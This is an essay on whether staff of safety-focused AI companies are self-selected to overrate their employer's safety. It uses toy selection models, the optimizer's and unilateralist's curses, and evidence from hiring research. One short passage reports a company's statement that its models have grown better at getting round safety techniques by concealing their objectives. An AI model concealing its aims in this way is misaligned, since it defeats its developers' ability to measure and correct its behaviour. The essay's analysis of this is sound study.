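# Self-selection and mission commitment among staff of safety-focused AI companies

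## The question, and what AI company staff are asked to judge

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, help with research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their staff supply many of the estimates of how dangerous AI is, including estimates for models that their own employer has built and wants to sell. Outsiders who rely on those estimates would like to know whether the staff see the danger more or less clearly than other people, or whether they were already a particular sort of person before they joined.

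A safety-focused company is a frontier AI company that presents reducing the dangers of AI as a reason it exists. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by a group of former OpenAI researchers, is the clearest example. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence. The prospectus for its stock-market listing, public since 26 October 2026, uses the phrase "Company Purpose" to mean developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. The phrase occurs 42 times in 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted that the company acknowledges in the same filing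 that people inside it share the concern.

### Why the estimates matter

Most of the people in a position to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release work for the company that built it. In its core views, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards for them. Under such a rule, staff still have to judge whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models, which helps, but only to the extent that the organisation is given access. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, writing in Mint in September 2026, reported that the company had recently refused a British AI security agency access to its latest model for testing.

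Companies publish these conclusions in risk reports. Forecasters, regulators and insurers who build their own models of AI risk cannot inspect the systems and have few other sources for numerical estimates, so an error made inside a company can reappear in work that looks independent of it.

The judging is also getting harder. Anthropic tells investors, in passages that Nolan quotes, that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives. It says this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment (how far a model's aims match what its developers intend). When tests are less conclusive, more depends on the people who interpret them.

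### Three beliefs

"How dangerous is AI?" is at least three questions, and a staff member's answer can be frightening for one and reassuring for another.

Overall AI risk is the probability a person assigns to AI, from any developer, causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People in the field call it p(doom). Much of the public first heard of the idea in September 2026, through statements by the Anthropic researchers Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected some of the better-known figures. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. These figures are less precise than they look, and they don't always refer to the same event. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things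 going "really, really badly", while Nolan gives a 10% to 25% chance of AI destroying humanity. Axios adds that inside a lab, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Own-model risk is a person's estimate of the danger from a specific model their employer has built. This is the belief relevant to deciding whether to release that model.

Strategy belief is the belief that the world is safer with one's employer building frontier AI than without it. It is a comparison between two worlds. A person holds it if, in their view,

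P(catastrophe | employer builds) < P(catastrophe | employer does not build),

and that can be true at 2% against 3% or at 60% against 70%.

Suppose an engineer named Ana works at an AI company. She puts the overall risk of an AI catastrophe at 15% over the next twenty years. She attributes ten of those percentage points to future systems from other developers, and nearly all of the remaining five to future systems from her own employer that are far more capable than anything that exists today. She gives the model her company will release next month a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, because it still fails at most of what that would require. She also thinks the overall risk would rise to 17% if her employer closed tomorrow. Ana can therefore be alarmed about AI, relaxed about next month's release and glad she took the job without contradicting herself.

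Anthropic took much the same position in 2023. Its essay "Core Views on AI Safety" said that no one knew how to train very powerful AI systems to reliably behave well, and that the results could be catastrophic. It ended by saying that the systems available at the time posed no imminent concern.

To keep her 15%, Ana has to think that some later model will be far more dangerous than this one. If she gave 0.01% to each of the next hundred frontier models from all developers together, the total would be only about 1%. If she means to stay until that more dangerous model comes and then object, she also has to think that somebody will notice when it does. But Anthropic itself has said that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot.

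A high overall risk is compatible with the strategy belief and can even strengthen it, since a careful developer might be worth more when the other developers are more dangerous. A high own-model risk counts against the strategy belief, because it is one of the downsides of the employer's existence. Someone who wants to go on thinking that their job does good therefore has little reason to play down AI risk in general, but some reason to play down the risk from their employer's own models. Dissonance theory, which concerns the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, gives one reason to expect people to do this, though whether they do is an empirical question.

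### The argument for building it anyway

Anthropic has set out the argument for the strategy belief more fully than most. The first claim is that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does. The evidence Anthropic offered in 2023 was mostly about scale. Computation going into the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and in 2019 several of its future founders had shown that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The second claim is that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. On their own, these two claims support safety research but not building frontier models.

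The step from one to the other is contentious, and Anthropic gave four reasons for it. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself against a written set of principles. Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that compelling evidence of this would come only from working with them.

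Frontier models are expensive to build, so the company needs revenue. In *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document describing the character it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic calls commercial success central to its mission. Success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Anthropic acknowledges that it is building what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and describes this as "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The company also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure.

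The value of the bet depends on how hard the safety problem turns out to be, and Anthropic sketched three cases in its core views. If safety is easy, catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does, and the company matters less. If it is hard but solvable, Anthropic finds ways to train safe systems and spreads them to others. This is the case where it expects to matter most. If safety is close to impossible, its role is to gather evidence of that and raise the alarm so that the world can stop. In that case, the argument depends on the company's staff recognising the situation and saying so, even though their employer's revenue depends on the opposite conclusion.

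### The objection, and the company's reply

Critics answer that a company like this speeds up the race it fears, because a strong new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic conceded the danger and called it a difficult trade-off. It offered some evidence of restraint, saying it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun releasing Claude only once the gap to the best public systems had narrowed. But if powerful AI was coming regardless by 2023, that was partly the founders' doing. By the company's own account in the same essay, the team that went on to found Anthropic had led the training of GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model.

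In his reading notes, *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive on risk for a different reason. He saw no discussion of the incentives of founders, funders or individual employees, although all of them would face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also found no explanation of why other labs would pay attention to the safety work Anthropic published. The columnist in Mint went further and called the logic circular and unfalsifiable, because by that reasoning nothing could ever make the company stop.

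Anthropic's reply, in a June 2026 blog post that the column quotes, is that slowing down would be good in itself, but if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe". The company seems to take the same position in its prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will bring in embedded outside evaluators on its own, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Mowshowitz also finds a claim in the filing that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. This is a commercial reason for speed, in addition to the safety reason.

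The reply is fairly strong against the demand that Anthropic stop, because one company's pause may achieve little if less careful rivals are close behind. It is weaker against the charge that Anthropic's presence has changed how fast those rivals move, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Some evidence could still bear on that charge, such as whether competitors copied Anthropic's safety practices or brought releases forward after its launches, so "unfalsifiable" probably overstates the problem. But neither side in this exchange measures the net effect, so both the staff who hold the strategy belief and the people who reject it are relying on judgement.

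### Selection and influence

Suppose a survey found that staff of a safety-focused company rated its latest model as safer than equally qualified outsiders did. Two processes could produce that gap, alone or together.

Selection means differences in belief that exist because of who applies, whom the company hires and who stays. Someone who thinks building frontier AI is reckless is unlikely to apply for a job doing it, and an employee who comes to think so may resign. Selection can produce large differences in belief even if nobody at the company has ever changed their mind.

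Influence is the change that working at the company causes in a person's beliefs. Some of it comes from information, because staff see unreleased models, test results and safeguards that failed. This can raise or lower their estimates of risk. An engineer may learn that a model cannot do something newspapers have warned about, or may watch it hide what it is doing. Estimates revised in light of this information should be better than an outsider's. The rest comes from motivation, when people hold a belief because it is comfortable or useful. Money is the obvious motive, as market expectations for Anthropic's total value run as high as $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times. Loyalty to colleagues or to the mission could have the same effect.

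Both processes can affect the same person, as the case of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows. He left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 and later wrote significant parts of Claude's constitution. According to a summary of his announcement, he thought the existential risks were substantial and that working inside a frontier company might be the most useful thing he could do about them. He held those views before he joined, so they belong to selection, while his shares came with the job. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025) he said that he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, but he still recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why he would take equity at all, when he might one day judge further training or deployment unsafe.

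Working at an AI company can influence different beliefs in different directions. When Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", it was referring to its expectation of rapid and momentous progress. That kind of bias would tend to raise a person's estimate of overall AI risk, but they could still judge their own team's latest model too favorably. A gap between the views of staff and outsiders therefore doesn't prove bias, and the lack of a gap doesn't rule it out, since selection and influence can cancel each other out.

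Two questions remain. Do people who join, stay at or leave frontier AI companies hold different views from other qualified people, and if so, in which direction? And does believing that their employer makes the world safer lead staff to rate its models as safer than they are?

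## Who applies to AI companies and who refuses

A researcher with a job offer from an AI company will usually weigh the pay, how interesting the work is and what else they could be doing. Some will also ask whether taking the job would make the world safer or more dangerous. A simple model puts these together. A person joins if

pay + interest + (m × R) − c > the value of their best alternative.

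R expresses the strategy belief as the number of percentage points by which the person thinks the company's existence lowers the probability of a catastrophe. It is negative if they think the company raises that probability. The weight m is how much they value each point, in the same units as the pay. The last term, c, is their reluctance to help build something dangerous, regardless of what difference their refusal would make. One new employee changes a company's effect only slightly, so a careful person would set m lower than if the whole reduction depended on them.

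Ana, the engineer in the earlier example, thinks the overall risk would rise from 15% to 17% if her employer closed, so her R is 2 points. Suppose a product-focused company (a frontier AI company that does not give reducing AI's dangers as a reason it exists) had offered her equally interesting work for $50,000 a year more. If each point of risk reduction is worth $30,000 a year to her and she has no other qualms, the mission is worth $60,000 a year, so she takes the lower-paid job. Another engineer with the same offers, values and estimate of overall AI risk, who thinks the safety-focused company removes only one point, values the mission at $30,000 and takes the higher-paid job.

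Overall AI risk matters here mostly because it limits R. If someone thinks there would be a 1% chance of catastrophe without the company, they can't credit the company with removing more than one percentage point. They might still join for the money or because they like the work, but the mission gives them little reason to prefer a safety-focused company to any other.

It is less obvious why very worried people would refuse. Someone who puts the risk at 60% and thinks the company removes a tenth of it has an R of 6 points, three times Ana's, so they need a further reason to refuse. They may think that frontier companies, including the careful ones, are the source of the danger, which makes R negative. They may think disaster is coming whatever any company does, which puts R close to zero. Or they may accept that the company does some good but be unwilling to help build something they expect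 to kill people, which makes c large. Anthropic says its job would be to raise the alarm if safety turned out to be close to impossible, which gives pessimists a reason to join, provided they trust the company to do that.

### One pool of researchers, two companies

Suppose 1,000 qualified researchers differ in their estimates of overall AI risk, as in the table below. A safety-focused company and a product-focused company each attract some of them. All the numbers are invented.

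| Overall AI risk | Researchers | Join the safety-focused company | Join the product-focused company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 8 (2%) | 24 (6%) |
| 5% | 300 | 15 (5%) | 15 (5%) |
| 20% | 200 | 30 (15%) | 4 (2%) |
| 60% | 100 | 3 (3%) | 0 (0%) |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 56 | 43 |
| **Mean estimate** | 11.9% | 15.4% | 4.2% |
| **Median estimate** | 5% | 20% | 1% |

The mean at the safety-focused company is (8 × 1 + 15 × 5 + 30 × 20 + 3 × 60) / 56, or 15.4%. Its median employee gives a figure four times as high as the median researcher's, but the mean is only 3.5 points higher, because most of the people who say 60% have stayed away. They make up 10% of the researchers and about 5% of the company's staff. The people who say 1% make up 40% of the researchers and 14% of the staff.

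A survey that treated "AI company staff" as a single group would miss these differences. Together, the 99 people at the two companies have a mean estimate of 10.5% and a median of 5%, close to the figures for the whole pool of researchers.

The result also depends on how many worried people refuse. If 10% instead of 15% of the people at 20% join the safety-focused company, and everyone at 60% refuses, the company has 43 staff with a mean of 11.2% and a median of 5%. Selection is still strong, since only 2% of the least worried group joined, but the staff look slightly less worried than the field. The entry model therefore can't show whether staff of a safety-focused company are more or less worried about AI than their peers. That requires data on what they believe, which a later section covers.

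### Why joiners overrate the company

The direction is much clearer for the strategy belief, since people who take a job because of its mission think the mission is working.

Suppose a company's true effect on overall AI risk is zero. Researchers can't observe this, so each estimates how much the company reduces the risk. Their estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so as many researchers think the company increases the risk as think it reduces it. People join only if they estimate a reduction of more than 5 points, because the job pays less than their alternatives or because they have qualms that only a large enough benefit would outweigh.

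To find what joiners believe on average, let μ be the true effect, σ the standard deviation and t the threshold for joining, and let α = (t − μ)/σ. The average estimate X among people above the threshold is

E[X | X > t] = μ + σ × φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α)),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of the curve that lies below a given point. This is the mean of a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with everything below the threshold cut off. For a standard normal variable z, that mean is the integral of zφ(z) from α upwards, divided by the share of people above α. The derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the integral is simply φ(α). Multiplying by σ and adding μ gives the formula.

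Here μ is 0, σ is 5 and t is 5, so α is 1. The standard normal curve has a height of 0.242 at 1, and 0.159 of its area lies above that point. The joiners' average belief is therefore 5 × 0.242 / 0.159, or about 7.6 points. Out of 1,000 researchers, 159 join, and on average they believe the company cuts the probability of catastrophe by 7.6 points, when it actually has no effect. The 841 who stay away believe on average that it raises the probability by 1.4 points, which is a smaller error.

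The table shows what happens with other true effects, keeping the scatter and the threshold the same.

| True effect of the company | Share who join | Joiners' average belief | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises risk by 5 points | 2.3% | 6.9-point reduction | 11.9 points |
| None | 15.9% | 7.6-point reduction | 7.6 points |
| Lowers risk by 5 points | 50% | 9.0-point reduction | 4.0 points |
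| Lowers risk by 10 points | 84.1% | 11.4-point reduction | 1.4 points |

Between the first row and the last, the true value changes by 15 points, but the staff's average belief changes by less than 5. An outsider who asked the staff whether their company does good would get much the same answer in every case. The share of people who join varies far more, so in this model it would be more useful to ask how many qualified people turned the company down because they thought it was harmful.

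Higher pay lowers the threshold for joining, because people no longer need a strong belief in the mission to make the job worthwhile. If everyone who thinks the company reduces risk at all joins, the average estimate of that reduction among staff falls from 7.6 points to 4.0. If the pay is good enough to also attract people who think the company adds up to 5 points of risk, the average falls to 1.4. A company that asks its staff to make a financial sacrifice therefore selects more strongly for people who overrate it.

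This kind of selection also affects how staff see their employer's models. The estimate of the company's effect is the danger it removes (for instance by spreading safety methods to other developers) minus the danger its present and future models add. A person can reach a high figure by overestimating the first or underestimating the second. If the two errors are independent and equally large, each accounts for half of the total, so joiners underestimate the danger from their employer's models by 3.8 points on average. They already do this on their first day, before the company has influenced them. If a survey found that the staff who believed most in the company also thought its models were the safest, selection alone could explain the result.

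The sizes depend on assumptions that are certainly too simple. Researchers read the same essays and talk to one another, so they share some of their errors, and a shared error shifts the estimates of joiners and refusers alike. If everyone had the same estimate, those who joined would be no more optimistic than those who refused, though all of them might be wrong.

### When the bias disappears

The economist Eric Van den Steen gave a general version of the argument in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004). He argued that someone who picks the action they think most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them. In his basic model, people choose from a limited set of actions and start with different beliefs about how likely each one is to succeed. Even without vanity or wishful thinking, everyone ends up believing that their own choice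 is at least as good as anybody else's and that other people are too optimistic about theirs.

Van den Steen showed that the same mechanism leads people to credit their successes to their own choice and blame their failures on outside causes. It also leads them to overestimate the precision of their estimates and their control over the outcome. If this carries over to AI companies, staff would tend to credit a year without accidents to the company's care and blame a bad year on the race with other developers.

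Choosing the best-looking of several options is enough to cause this, even without a strict threshold. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a calculation for options that are all worth zero. With three options, the best-looking one is overestimated by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with thirty, by about two. Suppose Ana had compared a university laboratory, a government institute and a safety-focused company as ways of reducing AI risk, and all three were useless. With errors of 5 points, her favourite would have looked about 4 points better than it was, on average.

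People can correct for this by treating their own first estimate as noisy. Suppose the true effects of companies like this one scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each person's estimate adds an error of the same size. Half of the variation in estimates is then noise, so a person's best guess is half of their first estimate. Someone who initially thinks the company removes 10 points should believe it removes 5. If everyone does this, joiners' beliefs are correct on average across many such companies, though they can still be too high for any one company. When the true effect is zero, only researchers with a first estimate above 10 points will join by mistake, which is 2.3% of them, compared with 15.9% without the correction.

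The people in Van den Steen's model don't make this correction and see no reason to. They differ in their prior beliefs, which they hold before seeing any evidence, and someone who trusts their own prior will take a disagreement as a sign that the other person is mistaken. Whether staff who overrate their employer are irrational therefore depends partly on how much weight a reasonable person should give to disagreement from other informed people, which philosophers have not settled.

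*Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, tested whether people make the correction in practice, using four studies with students and managers. The tasks included estimating house prices and the scores of job candidates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*. Participants behaved as if they didn't know that overestimating an option makes one more likely to choose it, and they were too optimistic about the options they chose. This optimism was stronger when the options were close in value, when there was more uncertainty and when there were more options. According to the theory the studies tested, people overestimate an option even before they choose it, so a wish to justify the choice afterwards can't be the whole explanation.

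Experience in a field doesn't seem to eliminate overconfidence. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a study in which chief financial officers gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the next year's return on the S&P 500 share index. The actual return fell inside those ranges only 33% of the time. People this sure of noisy estimates will correct them too little. The same review cites laboratory work by Camerer and Lovallo, in which people who overrated themselves relative to others were more likely to enter markets that rewarded the best performers.

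These participants were not AI researchers. The winner's curse (whoever acts on the most favourable of several noisy estimates tends to have overestimated) is familiar to people who worry about AI risk, so some of them probably discount their first impressions of a prospective employer. But they don't get the feedback that people get from house prices and share returns, because nobody has ever learned by how many points a company changed the risk of extinction. The average overestimate is probably smaller than the 7.6 points in the example, but it would be surprising if there were none.

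### How a company comes to agree with itself

If people join companies whose aims they believe in, the companies will be full of people who agree with one another. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, modelled how this happens. Beliefs become shared, often without anyone intending it, because firms screen applicants (discussed in the next section), people choose firms they agree with, and managers direct what staff learn together. The first two are forms of selection and the third is a form of influence.

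In the model, shared beliefs are stronger among a firm's more important employees. They also tend to be stronger in older and more successful firms, in firms whose manager has strong views, and in firms whose employees make important decisions. These beliefs persist even as staff come and go. Anthropic is young, but it is commercially successful, its chief executive has strong views about AI risk, and its staff make very important decisions. One would therefore expect a lot of agreement on the strategy belief there, especially among senior staff.

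That agreement is weak evidence that the belief is true. If a hundred people took a job because they thought the company made the world safer, their saying so afterwards adds little evidence beyond their having taken the job. Van den Steen also suggested that strong cultures and good performance may be linked because success produces shared beliefs, whereas managers tend to think the culture produces the success. A company that prospers while its staff believe in its mission may conclude that the mission explains its success, when the success is part of the reason the staff believe in the mission.

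### Founders and the unilateralist's curse

Founders are subject to a stronger version of the same problem. When several bidders in an auction estimate the value of the same item, the winning bidder has probably overestimated it, which is known as the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) pointed out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that all the other participants thought the price was too high, and that they may include everyone in the world with an interest in the item.

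In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who are trying to do good. Each of them could take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and will do so only if they think it would benefit everyone. A harmful action still goes ahead if just one of them mistakenly judges it beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

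The probability that at least one person acts is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N,

where V is the true value of the action, N is the number of people who could take it, and F is the cumulative distribution of their errors, which they make independently. Take an action whose true value is −1, meaning that it is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors. Each person judges correctly 84.1% of the time. With one person, the chance of a mistaken go-ahead is 15.9%, which is also the share of joiners in the earlier example, because in both cases an error of one standard deviation is enough. With four people it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

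If ten groups of researchers could each start a safety-focused company, and starting one would make the world somewhat more dangerous, at least one group would probably do it. This would be true even if all ten cared only about the common good and none was biased towards going ahead. Whether a company gets started depends on the most optimistic group's estimate, which gets worse as the number of groups grows, even though the average estimate gets better.

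One remedy is for each potential founder to ask what the company would be worth if everyone else who could start one thought it a bad idea. Thaler (1988) described the equivalent for auctions, where a rational bidder must estimate what the item is worth if they win. He noted that even bidders who understand this may correct too little. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the correction for a simple case in which true values and errors are equally spread out. One person acting alone can go ahead on any estimate above zero, but with two people each should wait for an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four people above 1. If the standard deviation of the errors is 5 points, four potential founders should each hold back unless they think the company would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 5 points.

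Bostrom and colleagues also considered letting everyone who could take the action vote on it, which would make the median opinion decisive. They noticed a flaw, which is that the vote would exclude people who lack the means to act only because they decided long ago that the action was a bad idea. A vote among the heads of frontier AI companies on whether to build frontier AI would likewise leave out nearly everyone who had considered founding such a company and decided against it.

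The best historical parallel to the strategy belief is probably the physicist Joseph Rotblat, whom Bostrom and colleagues discuss. His case for building the atomic bomb depended on what somebody worse would do otherwise. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because the Germans were likely to be working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

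The parallel with AI companies is imperfect. In the model, the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it, whereas Anthropic argues that it matters a great deal who builds frontier AI. Frontier AI was also already under development when Anthropic started, so the founders were deciding whether to add another developer. And because they had worked together at OpenAI and seen much of the same evidence, their estimates were not independent. That weakens the curse, since there were fewer separate chances for someone to make a large mistake, but it doesn't protect them from a mistake they all shared.

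Competition between developers is a reason both for and against starting a new AI company. Thaler observed that when more bidders enter an auction, a bidder has to bid higher to win but also has more reason to suspect that winning means overpaying. Similarly, if many groups can build frontier AI, somebody is more likely to do so anyway, which strengthens the case for a careful developer. But whoever starts the next company is also more likely to be the one who has misjudged its effects.

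The curse can also work against caution. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when everyone has to cooperate and any one person can spoil the result. A pause in AI development that needs every frontier company to take part will fail if a single company thinks the pause is a mistake, even if that company is honestly trying to do what is best. Scientists have sometimes managed to keep a pause in place. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar and agreed on guidelines.

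*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that lone action needs discouraging. It emphasizes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues in the original paper, that it is far from clear whether history would have gone better if everyone had deferred to the group. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. They add that people in the past were perhaps too deferential for other reasons, so some excess boldness helped.

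That second reply doesn't obviously help a critic of AI companies, since unusual ventures still need boldness. But humanity survived its past mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when an action is irreversible, and the good results of earlier mavericks offer limited reassurance about a technology that might cause extinction. It's fair to conclude that founders should discount their own confidence according to how many other people could have done the same thing and chose not to, though this doesn't mean they were wrong to go ahead.

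### Are people who study AI risk selected for believing in it?

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often make a similar argument about those who study the danger. They argue that hardly anyone spends a career on a problem they think is imaginary, so AI safety researchers can be expected to give high estimates of the risk. On this view, those estimates are weak evidence that AI is dangerous, just as most theologians' belief in God is weak evidence that God exists.

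The first part of this is correct, and the effect could be large. If independent AI safety organisations attract none of the earlier example's 1,000 researchers whose estimate is 1%, 1% of those at 5%, 10% of those at 20% and 20% of those at 60%, they end up with 43 safety researchers. The mean estimate among those 43 is 37.6%, against 11.9% for the whole pool, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything.

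One common reply is that selection affects the other side as well. Surveys have found that superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) give lower estimates of AI risk than specialists do. But forecasters who came to think the risk was high might have left general forecasting to work on it, which would make the remaining forecasters a selected group too. This is true in principle, but the two effects needn't be equal. When a small group leaves a large one, its average ends up much further from the original average than the average of those who remain. In the example, the mean among the 957 people who did not become safety researchers falls only from 11.9% to 10.7%. Losing a few worried members could matter more if the forecasters were a small group to begin with.

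Another version of the complaint is that safety researchers' jobs and status depend on people taking the risk seriously. Defenders answer that anyone who wanted money or fame would have chosen a different career. That answer works better for researchers at charities than for those at frontier AI companies, who may own very valuable shares. But owning shares gives researchers a reason to want the company to do well, which is little reason to tell the public that its products might kill everyone.

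The better reply is that self-selection explains the views of many groups equally well, though some of them may be right and others wrong. One could say that people who build AI chose their careers because they think it is safe, and that they profit from saying so. One could also say that climate scientists and experts on nuclear war chose their fields because they were already worried about climate change and nuclear war.

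Bayes' rule shows what the complaint does achieve. To update on the fact that safety researchers are worried, one multiplies the prior odds that the risk is high by

P(researchers are worried | risk is high) / P(researchers are worried | risk is low).

If selection guarantees that the researchers would be worried whether the risk is high or low, the probability of their worry is close to 1 in both cases. The ratio of the two probabilities is then also close to 1, and the odds stay the same. Their worry is therefore not evidence of either high or low risk, so a sceptic can't conclude that AI is safe just because these people are self-selected.

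Some evidence about AI risk is harder to explain by self-selection. The concern of someone who spent years making AI more capable, then moved into safety work because of what they had seen, is stronger evidence than the concern of someone who was worried from the start. Even this evidence can mislead, because people who become less worried tend to leave the field, and then nobody counts them among its experts. Anyone can check predictions about specific events once the date has passed, and can examine an argument without knowing who made it.

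The claim that AI company staff overrate their employer must also be testable, and it is. It predicts that people who accept a job at a safety-focused company think better of its effect on the world than equally qualified people who turned the same job down. But confirming this would not show that the company does no good, because joiners would overestimate its effect even if it lowered the risk by 10 points.

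## How hiring, growth and departures change the mix of views

The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model in 1987 to describe how a workforce forms. In this model, people apply to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations hire applicants who seem to fit, and employees who turn out not to fit leave, so the staff become more alike over time. Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, gave the failed merger of Chrysler and Mercedes as an example, arguing that it couldn't work because the two companies had different kinds of people.

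In Schneider's model, "selection" means only the employer's choice among applicants, though all three steps are selection in the broader sense, as opposed to influence. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, explains that Schneider and his co-authors expected the result to be harmful because organisations would become ingrown and resistant to change.

Later tests partly support the model. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) compared about 13,000 managers in 142 organisations and found that their personalities differed by organisation and by industry. That doesn't prove the managers within an organisation were alike, or that they were becoming more so. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) made this objection and followed companies over time instead. According to a summary by the Fox School of Business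 (2018), the study covered three South Korean companies, in manufacturing, banking and pharmaceuticals. Staff within the companies became more alike, especially in extraversion. Hiring decisions contributed most to this, while differences between the companies came mainly from who applied.

The evidence that people seek out employers who share their values is weaker. Billsberry compared 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with other people looking for similar work. The applicants' values matched the kind of work they wanted, but after allowing for that, he found no sign that they had picked companies whose values they shared. An earlier experiment by Bretz, Ash and Dreher, *Do People Make the Place?*, offered each participant a choice between jobs at two organisations. Participants who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement, but not in any other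 need measured.

Results on departures are mixed too. Billsberry describes a study of 93 top management teams at American banks, in which executives who differed more from their colleagues were more likely to leave. But the differences were in things like age and education, not beliefs. Another study, of 344 managers in four British organisations, found that senior managers were no closer to their organisation's typical personality than junior ones. If people who don't fit tend to leave, one would expect senior managers to be closer.

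None of these studies measured beliefs about whether an employer's product might kill people. Unlike Anthropic, utility companies also don't publish essays on whether they should exist, so Billsberry's result probably understates how much the mission matters to safety researchers applying to Anthropic, though it may accurately describe accountants applying there. If most people choose jobs for the kind of work rather than the employer's values, the mix of views at an AI company will depend heavily on its mix of jobs.

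### Hiring people who sincerely see less danger

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a November 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that good people can staff a reckless company. In its deliberately crude example, an AI company can either release a system that has a 10% chance of destroying the world or hold it back and lose 20% of its market share. If the company cared only about money, it would release the system, because the end of the world is no worse for its finances than bankruptcy. Its employees would presumably object, unless the company had hired only people who thought the risk was small. Those employees would sincerely believe that releasing the system was the right decision.

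Suppose the true risk is 10%, and ten equally qualified candidates estimate it at 1%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 24%. Their average estimate is correct. If the company hires only those whose estimate is 5% or less, it gets three people with an average estimate of 2.3%, without lying to them or pressuring them.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Interviewers might never mention risk but prefer candidates who seem keen to launch products or a good "culture fit", and those candidates might happen to be less worried. The post also suggests that competition favours companies whose practices help their profits, whatever their reasons for adopting them. Such indirect effects make the argument hard to test. One commenter on the post warned that if a study found no bias, someone could always reply that the real mechanism was more indirect. Still, a company could compare the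 risk estimates of accepted candidates with those of equally qualified candidates it rejected.

At a safety-focused company, an interviewer who asks candidates why they want to work there may favour people who take AI risk seriously, but the question counts against any of them who suspect the company of adding to that risk. Hiring for mission commitment can therefore produce staff who are both more worried about AI than their peers and more confident in their employer. Some candidates will work out what the interviewer wants to hear and say it, which weakens both effects.

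Another commenter thought it at least as important that employees may know their company is taking a risk and support it anyway, because they believe its bankruptcy would give more power to less responsible rivals. The commenter found it worrying that people at so many AI companies hold this strategy belief about their own. They can't all be right if a failed company's customers would go to its existing rivals, because the least careful company's rivals are all at least as careful as it is.

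In reply to the post, an OpenAI researcher who posts as leogao wrote that selective hiring is "very real". Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, according to leogao, and those who join and care a lot often become very stressed and leave. In leogao's view, the vast majority of staff do not think of extinction from AI as a serious possibility, probably most do not really take seriously the idea of AI as capable as people, and many justify their work by saying that somebody else would do it if they didn't.

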